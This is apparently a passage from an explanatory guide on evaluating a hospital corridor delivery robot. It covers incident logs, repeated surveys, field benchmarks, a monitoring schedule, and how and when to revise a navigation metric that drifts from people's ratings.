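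Complaint and incident logs are better for rare and serious events, which a survey of 60 people would probably miss. Their main weakness is that reporting takes effort. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026), a woman says that a robot weighing about 150 pounds hit her from behind and came at her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, but reporting it took about ten phone calls and half a day. The operator, Avride, called the event "minor contact" during a turn. Avride had reported the incident to the state, which requires a report within 24 hours, and officials said it was the first such report in Pennsylvania. The company does not publish figures on incidents or complaints.

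The two accounts of the same bump show why an incident log should include the person's own description as well as the operator's category. The log should also count trips or encounters, because twice as many complaints from three times as many trips is an improvement. If the hospital puts a phone number on the robot, complaints may rise because reporting has become easier. A survey from the same months can help show whether people's experience has got worse.

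Public incident databases collect cases from many places, but their entries need checking. In the OECD entry *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), the AI-generated summary lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but the explanation below it refers to humanoid robots and states that the article describes no realised harm. An automated count could put this entry in the wrong category.

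Repeated surveys can follow the same people or question new ones each time. Following the same people shows whether they get used to the robot, and it takes fewer of them to detect a change. If ratings have a standard deviation of σ and each person's two ratings have a correlation of r, the standard error of the average change for n people is

σ × √(2(1 − r)/n).

If the same 40 people rate the robot twice, with a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.6 between their ratings, the standard error of the change in the mean is 0.14 points, compared with 0.22 for two separate groups of 40. But the people in the panel soon stop being newcomers, and those who dislike the robot may avoid the corridor or drop out, so the hospital needs ratings from new people as well.

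Written accounts of failed encounters help identify problems nobody thought to ask about. Axelsson and colleagues recommend that the observer write in detail in the first person, fill gaps and cut unnecessary material some hours later, and add a reflection on what the event means. They don't claim that the accounts show how common a failure is, but engineers can use the logs for that. If a nurse describes the robot stopping in front of a patient's door, engineers can search the logs for all stops near doors, count them, and recreate the most frequent or dangerous cases in a laboratory.

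Researchers have also tried to make field tests more systematic. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, evaluated robots that cleaned a park, cleaned a pedestrian underpass and helped visitors in a library. Between 2023 and 2025 they held one planning workshop and two on-site evaluations of each robot, in increasingly realistic conditions. The teams deploying the robots proposed metrics, and a panel of experts in robotics, human–robot interaction, safety and economics revised them. The panel set the pass criteria before each test.

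As conditions became more realistic, uniform metrics captured only part of what went wrong. The guideline for judging interaction worked best when evaluators picked the parts that suited each robot. Industrial safety tests are designed for healthy adult workers who know the risks, so the safety experts had to adapt them for places with children and elderly people. Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that evaluations in different settings should share a procedure for choosing metrics instead of a fixed list of metrics. The procedure covers task performance, interaction quality, safety and economic viability, and safety is always compulsory. Because the metrics varied by setting, they could make few direct numerical comparisons between the three robots. Two evaluations per robot are also too few to show how people get used to it.

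### A schedule for the corridor robot

The hospital could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are a suggestion for one robot on a few wards.

| When | What to collect | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Deliveries, delays, smallest gaps, who gave way, time spent blocking doors, number of encounters, battery level and software version | The robot's log |
| Every week | Complaints, near misses and written accounts of failures | Staff, patients and visitors |
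| Every month | A few short questions straight after an encounter | 30 regular staff and 30 people meeting the robot for the first time |
| Every three months | The same questions, plus an open question about problems | The same 40 staff and long-term patients, including wheelchair users |
| After each major update | A supervised trial before general use | People who have never met the robot |

The log includes battery level because it can affect speed, as Francis and colleagues note. Without this record, engineers might blame a new controller for slow trips that a worn battery caused. The hospital should investigate any injury the same day.

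To compare the metric with the ratings, both have to be on the same scale. At launch, the team fits a simple formula that converts the robot's score into a predicted rating from 1 to 5, and then freezes the formula. Each month it calculates

gap = predicted average rating − actual average rating,

separately for staff and newcomers. In this invented example, the metric rewards large distances, and the staff gradually learn to keep clear.

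| Month | Predicted rating | Staff rating | Newcomers' rating | Gap for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

If 80% of encounters are with staff, the overall average in month 12 is 4.04 and the gap is only 0.26. The hospital wouldn't notice anything unless it looked at newcomers separately.

A reasonable rule is that when the gap in either group exceeds half a point in either direction, the team questions another 60 people from that group and revises the metric if the gap is still above half a point. If individual ratings differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 point, a monthly sample of 30 has a standard error of 0.18. A metric that is still accurate would then trigger an unnecessary follow-up about once every seven years. If the true gap is 0.75, there is about a 90% chance in any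 one month that the first survey will detect it and the second will confirm it. To catch smaller gaps, a hospital has to interview more people.

Two other events should lead to a revision without waiting for the average. One is a trip that hurt or badly frightened someone but still got a good score, because one such case shows that the metric leaves out something important. The other is an update that clearly raises the score while ratings fall in a survey large enough to detect the change.

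Low ratings alone don't justify changing the metric, because if the score falls with them, the metric is working and the robot needs repair. A gap between score and ratings can also appear because people have come to expect more from robots. To check, the hospital can ask this year's raters to judge recordings from the first month. If they rate the old recordings lower than people did at the time, standards have changed, and the team may only need to refit the conversion from score to rating. If they rate the old recordings as before, the metric is missing something about the robot's current behaviour or how people now respond to it. In the example, the team could replace distance with a measure of who gave way.

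### What a revision costs

When the formula changes, scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Suppose the robot scores 0.80 under the old formula in one year and 0.70 under the new one in the next. If the team applies the new formula to the first year's logs and gets 0.66, the robot has improved, even though its reported score fell.

The hospital can recalculate old scores only if it has kept the positions and times used to compute them. It can't recover data the robot never recorded or answers to questions nobody asked. But keeping more data raises privacy concerns. CBS News reports that lawsuits in Chicago accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting facial and hand data through their robots' cameras, which both companies deny. Anonymous positions are enough for most navigation metrics, and the hospital can delete the video once it has checked the trips that need a closer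 look.

The team should run the old and new metrics side by side for several months and publish both with version numbers. Some figures, such as deliveries completed and injuries per 10,000 encounters, should keep the same definition so that at least part of the record stays comparable. The hospital should agree on the rules for revision in advance and have someone outside the development team approve each change. Otherwise, engineers could respond to a bad year by choosing a formula that makes the results look better.

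How readily a metric should be revised depends on what its scores are used for. A public leaderboard becomes much less useful if its scores change meaning every few months, so its organisers might collect changes and introduce them once a year. The hospital uses its metric mainly to decide how the robot should drive now. If newcomers are consistently less comfortable than the score predicts, correcting the metric is worth a break in the yearly chart, and a fault that affects safety shouldn't wait for the next annual revision.
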